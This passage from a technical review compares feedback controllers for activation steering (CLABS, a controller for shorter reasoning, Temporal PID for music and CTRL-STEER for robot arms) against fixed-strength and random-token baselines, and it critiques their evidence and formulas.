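| CTRL-STEER, PID version | height or speed of the robot's gripper | outside the network, once per movement | one value from 0 to 20, written to ten neurons | PID |
| CTRL-STEER, trained version | activations of the ten neurons and their latest change, the previous action, and progress through the task | inside the network, once per movement | a separate value for each of the ten neurons | policy trained by reinforcement learning |

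Comparing a controller with an unsteered run shows whether the controller has any effect, but not whether the feedback helps. Testing the feedback requires a comparison with steering that ignores the signal but steers the same share of tokens or has the same average strength. Only some of these experiments include this second comparison.

### CLABS at equal budgets

Eshraghi and colleagues tested CLABS on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering was meant to reduce toxicity in continuations of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and to make continuations of neutral sentences fearful or sad. A separate classifier scored each continuation, and they measured the effect as the change in score from the unsteered model. All the gates used the same direction and strength and steered the same share of tokens, so they differed only in which tokens they steered.

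CLABS and a simpler rule, which steers every token whose projection falls below a threshold, had the largest effects among the gates in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of steering randomly chosen tokens. The gap closed as the budget grew, since a gate that steers nearly every token steers almost the same tokens as random selection would. On the emotion targets, CLABS reached 89 to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering about half of them.

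The program keeps the projection between 0 and 40 after each push, which probably favours gates that use the projection to decide when to push. On Gemma, the push against toxicity is −35. Leaving aside the rescaling step, a token with a projection of 30 moves by 30 before it reaches the lower limit, while a token with a projection of 5 moves by only 5. A random gate uses much of its budget on tokens with low projections, where a push has little effect.

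Eshraghi and colleagues tested which part of the controller matters by removing its terms one at a time and recalibrating each variant to steer half of the tokens. The test used Gemma, the toxicity target and 64-token continuations. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent prose.

| Rule | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
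| no steering | | 8.4 |
| constant probability (open loop) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| running average of errors only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

This is the clearest evidence that feedback helps, because the open-loop rule steers as many tokens with the same strength but achieves half as much. Three quarters of the improvement comes from responding to the current token. Memory of earlier errors adds the remaining 0.03, only 1.5 times the standard deviation across the three seeds. This small contribution is consistent with the published settings, where the controller's gain on the running average is a fifth of its gain on the current error.

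### Whether the steered answers are still useful

A model could become less toxic by writing nonsense, so Eshraghi and colleagues also steered the models while they answered 200 open-ended instructions from a benchmark called AlpacaEval. Two judge models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. A win rate of 50% means that the judge had no preference. These are the results for Gemma with the push against toxicity:

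| Rule | Tokens steered (%) | Win rate, GPT-5-mini (%) | Win rate, Sonnet (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 0 | | | 23.0 |
| every token | 100 | 43.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| random tokens | 50 | 50.1 | 52.3 | 30.2 |
| high-entropy tokens | 50 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 28.1 |
| projection below a threshold | 50 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 24.5 |
| CLABS | 50 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 23.9 |

Steering every token made the answers worse, while the two rules based on the projection did no measurable harm. Oddly, the judges preferred the two rules' answers to the unsteered ones, even though they were instructed to ignore tone and safety. The preference is also weak at other budgets. GPT-5-mini chose the CLABS answer 52.5% of the time with 20% of tokens steered and 51.0% of the time with 80% steered, both within one standard deviation of no preference.

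The threshold rule, which has no memory, matched or beat CLABS on win rate under both judges at all three budgets in this experiment. CLABS had slightly lower perplexity each time. Eshraghi and colleagues recommend CLABS for tight budgets and call the threshold rule a simpler, competitive choice at larger ones.

Fear was harder to combine with helpfulness, because choosing tokens well can't remove a conflict between the target emotion and the user's request. With half of Gemma's tokens steered towards fear, GPT-5-mini preferred the CLABS answer only 44.6% of the time, compared with 40.7% for random steering and 47.3% for a gate that ignores the emotion and steers the tokens a sparse autoencoder reconstructs best.

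The automatic scoring is also weak because a classifier may score a text highly for naming an emotion that it hardly conveys. In one printed example, the prompt was "Let's be friends!!" and the target emotion was fear. Both projection rules produced text that opens with "I'm not a big fan of the word" followed by "fear". No human readers rated the outputs.

### Shorter mathematical reasoning

Bharadwaj's controller was tested on 77 GSM8K problems with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.6%, and the average answer length fell 23%, from 1,026 tokens to 790.

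The accuracy figures correspond to 66 and 69 correct answers. The most favourable case for the controller is that it fixed three problems and broke none. Even then, if each change were equally likely to be a fix or a break, all three would go the same way 25% of the time. The model also samples its tokens at random, so a second unsteered run could easily differ by three problems. The cut in length is more promising, though it too comes from one small set of problems, and Bharadwaj describes the work as a proof of concept.

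The published table compares only the unsteered model and the controller. Bharadwaj argues that a constant push strong enough to suppress the worst passages would also suppress useful reasoning. This is a sensible reason to use feedback, but the table has no constant push for comparison. Bharadwaj did not remove the controller's terms one by one either. The controller lowers the sampling temperature as it pushes harder, and less random sampling could change both accuracy and length without any steering. An unsteered run at a temperature of 0.3 would separate the two effects.

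The printed algorithm also has two features that conflict with the description of the method. At each token, it changes the strength α as follows, where e is the estimated probability of redundancy minus the target of 0.5:

new α = α + 0.05 e + I + 0.001 × (change in e)

I is the running sum of 0.001 e, which the program limits to a magnitude of 0.2. The algorithm makes this update only when e is greater than 0.2. The first term is then at least 0.01, I is positive, and the last term can subtract no more than 0.0003, so the strength can rise but never fall. If the classifier reported a probability of 0.9 at every token, α would reach its limit of 0.4 after 17 updates. The controller would then steer with constant strength, even if the reasoning became perfectly economical.

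The equations in the text have no such condition, and under them the strength does fall when e is negative. Bharadwaj explains the margin of 0.2 as a way to ignore classifier noise near the target, which suggests that the test was meant to apply to the absolute value of e. In that case, the strength would start falling once the probability dropped below 0.3.

Even then, the three terms would not have their usual effects, because each update adds to the previous strength. Adding 0.05 e at every token is integral control. The term I is already a sum and gets summed again, and the derivative term adds up to a proportional response with a gain of only 0.001. A controller dominated by integral action responds slowly, and this one also uses an average that is many tokens old.

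The other conflict is about the sign of the steering vector. Bharadwaj defines the vector as the average hidden state of redundant chunks minus that of necessary ones, and the controller adds it with a strength that can't be negative. As printed, the formula pushes the model towards redundancy, although the text describes the controller as only able to push away from it. The answers got shorter, so the program probably subtracts the vector and the formula has a sign error. Anyone rebuilding the controller from the paper should test both directions.

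### Smooth changes in generated music

Prokopiou and colleagues' model writes music as a sequence of note events. Their steering method adds λ times a vector to the 4,096 features of a sparse autoencoder, keeps only the 128 strongest, and converts the result back into a hidden state. If λ is small, the added features may not be among the 128 kept, and then the steering is lost. Raising λ gradually without feedback, to make the music climb smoothly, therefore has no effect at first and then causes a sudden jump. The controller avoids this by accumulating the error until λ is large enough.

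It is unclear whether the controller takes its reading before or after the push. According to the project page of Prokopiou and colleagues, it measures whether the steered features survive the cut, which only a reading taken after the push could show. But the paper's formulas compute λ for each token from the features of that token's incoming state, so the reading has to come first.

The ablation supports the formulas. With only the proportional term, which has a gain of 1, λ averaged 0.664, so the average error was also about 0.664. Adding the integral term raised the average λ to 1.136. The program limits that term's contribution to 0.5 (0.05 × 10), so the average error was still at least 0.636. The push became 71% stronger, but the error hardly changed. It should have changed more if the reading contained the push. The small change also means that the feedback is weak and that the gains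 and the setpoint largely determine the strength.

In the pitch test, the controller settled at a λ of about 1.15. The integral term contributes at most 0.5, so the error must be about 0.65, which leaves the signal well short of its setpoint of 2.0. Prokopiou and colleagues call the integral term essential, and it is needed to push λ over the threshold, but it does not bring the error to zero.

For higher pitch, the controller raised the average from 68.79 semitones to 72.65, using 62% less strength than a fixed λ of 3.0, which reached a similar 72.30. On a measure of how far the music departs from a reference collection, the output scored 381.5 without steering, 461.9 with the controller and 487.7 with the fixed λ, so the controller increased the departure by about a quarter less than the fixed λ did.

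The 62% depends on the choice of 3.0 for the fixed push. A lower fixed λ might have worked as well for pitch, but Prokopiou and colleagues tried lower values only for note length. There, the fixed push won:

| Steering towards longer notes | Average λ | Note length (ticks) | Notes that fit one scale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 7.99 | 94.1 |
| Temporal PID | about 1.0 | 18.87 | 84.7 |
| fixed | 1.0 | 21.19 | 91.3 |
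| fixed | 3.0 | 24.41 | 93.7 |

At the same average strength, the fixed push lengthened the notes more than the controller did and damaged the harmony less. Prokopiou and colleagues tested whether rapid changes in λ caused the damage by letting the controller update only every 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The share of notes in one scale stayed between 84% and 86%. They attribute the damage to the way the controller varies λ over a piece and list it as a limitation.

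The paper's overall score for quality loss, which combines three musical statistics, is too noisy to show whether the controller or the fixed push does less damage when steering pitch. The controller scored 0.45 and the fixed push 0.64, where lower is better, but the unsteered music scored 1.73, worse than both. Across the paper's appendices, runs with the controller's standard settings for pitch scored from 0.07 to 3.54.

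Temporal PID can also reverse direction, steering a piece upwards, holding it, and then bringing it back. In the four scenarios, it recovered between 15% and 74% of the original shift, compared with 7% to 62% when the program stopped steering. A fixed push in the opposite direction would have been a closer comparison, since stopping applies no force.

### A loop that closes through the robot

The models in the CTRL-STEER experiments take a camera image and an instruction, and they output tokens that encode the next movement of an arm. The main one, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, who built CTRL-STEER, selected ten neurons whose output promotes words such as "up" and "forward". In the PID version, the controller overwrites all ten with the same value:

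α = 4.0 e + 0.5 × (sum of errors) + 1.0 × (change in e)

It limits α to between 0 and 20. The error e is the target minus the gripper's measured height or speed. The target height is twice the starting height, and the target speed is 30 centimetres per second.

In this version, the signal comes from the robot, so the feedback loop closes outside the network. Changing the neurons can alter the reading only by moving the arm. This rules out a sawtooth caused by the controller reacting to its own push, and it rules out false success when the reading merely includes that push. However, the controller has to wait for the arm, and anything in the room that affects the arm also affects the signal.

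Babu and colleagues say that fixed strengths often cause overcorrection, oscillation and failed tasks. In one example, a fixed push lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave it was supposed to go into. A fixed push can't react to anything, so an oscillation would have to come from the model, which receives a new image before each movement and adjusts to correct the last one.

Their main test covers the four task collections of the LIBERO benchmark, each with ten tasks and 20 attempts per task. The table averages over the four:

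| Method | Success, height (%) | Gripper height (m) | Success, speed (%) | Gripper speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 71.4 | 0.79 | 71.4 | 14.2 |
| fixed, 5 | 70.8 | 0.79 | 71.6 | 14.4 |
| fixed, 10 | 71.3 | 0.79 | 57.9 | 14.1 |
| fixed, 20 | 27.4 | 0.76 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| PID | 71.0 | 0.79 | 72.5 | 14.3 |
| trained policy | 73.9 | 0.79 | 76.1 | 14.2 |

The PID controller avoided the task failures caused by a fixed strength of 20. But the arm under PID control moved no higher and no faster than the unsteered arm, so its success rate mostly reflects how little the controller changed the robot's behavior. Average height is a crude measure because the arm has to come down to grasp things, so Babu and colleagues prefer the area above a height threshold. That area rose by only 1.5% on average under the PID controller, and by more under a fixed strength of 10.

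The published gains suggest why the controller had so little effect on speed. The typical error is about 16 centimetres per second. If the program measured error in centimetres per second, the proportional term alone would be 64, and the controller would stay at its limit of 20, a strength at which fixed steering failed almost every task. In metres per second, the proportional term is 0.64, and an integral over the stated horizon of 20 steps adds about 1.6. The total strength of roughly 2.2 is less than half the weakest fixed strength tested.

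The trained policy reads the ten neurons' activations instead of the arm's height or speed, and chooses a separate value for each neuron. Training rewarded it for meeting the steering target and completing the task, one task at a time. Its gain of 4.7 points in the speed test is about twice the standard error expected with 800 attempts per method. Since the arm got no faster, the policy probably learned to help with the tasks instead of steering.

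Results were better on a second set of pick-and-place tasks, from BridgeData V2. The PID controller raised the area above the height threshold by 21% and the speed by 12%, and the success rate rose from 40% to about 46%. A fixed strength of 20 increased the area slightly more but cut the success rate to 12.5%. The comparison did not include weaker fixed strengths, so it shows only that feedback works better than a fixed strength that is far too high.

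### How much comes from steering less

Steering fewer tokens improves fluency even when the tokens are chosen at random. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steered each token with a fixed probability, regardless of the text. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. On Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

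On AlpacaEval, steering Gemma against toxicity at every token raised perplexity by 18.2 points over the unsteered model. Steering a random half of the tokens instead removed 11.0 of those points, or 60%. Using the projection threshold to choose which half to steer removed another 5.7, and the memory in CLABS removed 0.6 more. Roughly, then, most of the improvement in fluency came from steering less, about a third from responding to the current token, and very little from tracking earlier tokens.

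Feedback matters more for the strength of the effect. On Gemma, CLABS reduced toxicity twice as much as random steering when both steered half the tokens. On Llama, random steering already achieves 95% of the full effect, so a controller can add almost nothing at the same budget. The two findings come from different models and somewhat different set-ups, but they suggest that feedback is most useful when the budget is small or the model is hard to steer.

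CLABS's lead at small budgets may also be partly due to the choice of steering strength. In the CLABS experiments, Eshraghi and colleagues set the strength once for each model and target and used it for every gate and budget. Their coin-flip study found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so both CLABS and the random gate could have benefited from a stronger push at small budgets. Retuning the strength for each gate at each budget would show how much of the two- to threefold lead remains.

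The CLABS comparisons also leave out a plain push at lower strength. Pushing every token at half strength gives the same total push as pushing half of the tokens at full strength, and in the linear model of the loop both raise the average signal equally. Vitenko's result provides a similar baseline for reasoning models. Without a controller, a fixed push at paragraph breaks nearly halved the length of another small model's answers with little loss of accuracy. That result comes from the full GSM8K test set, while Bharadwaj's 23% comes from 77 problems.
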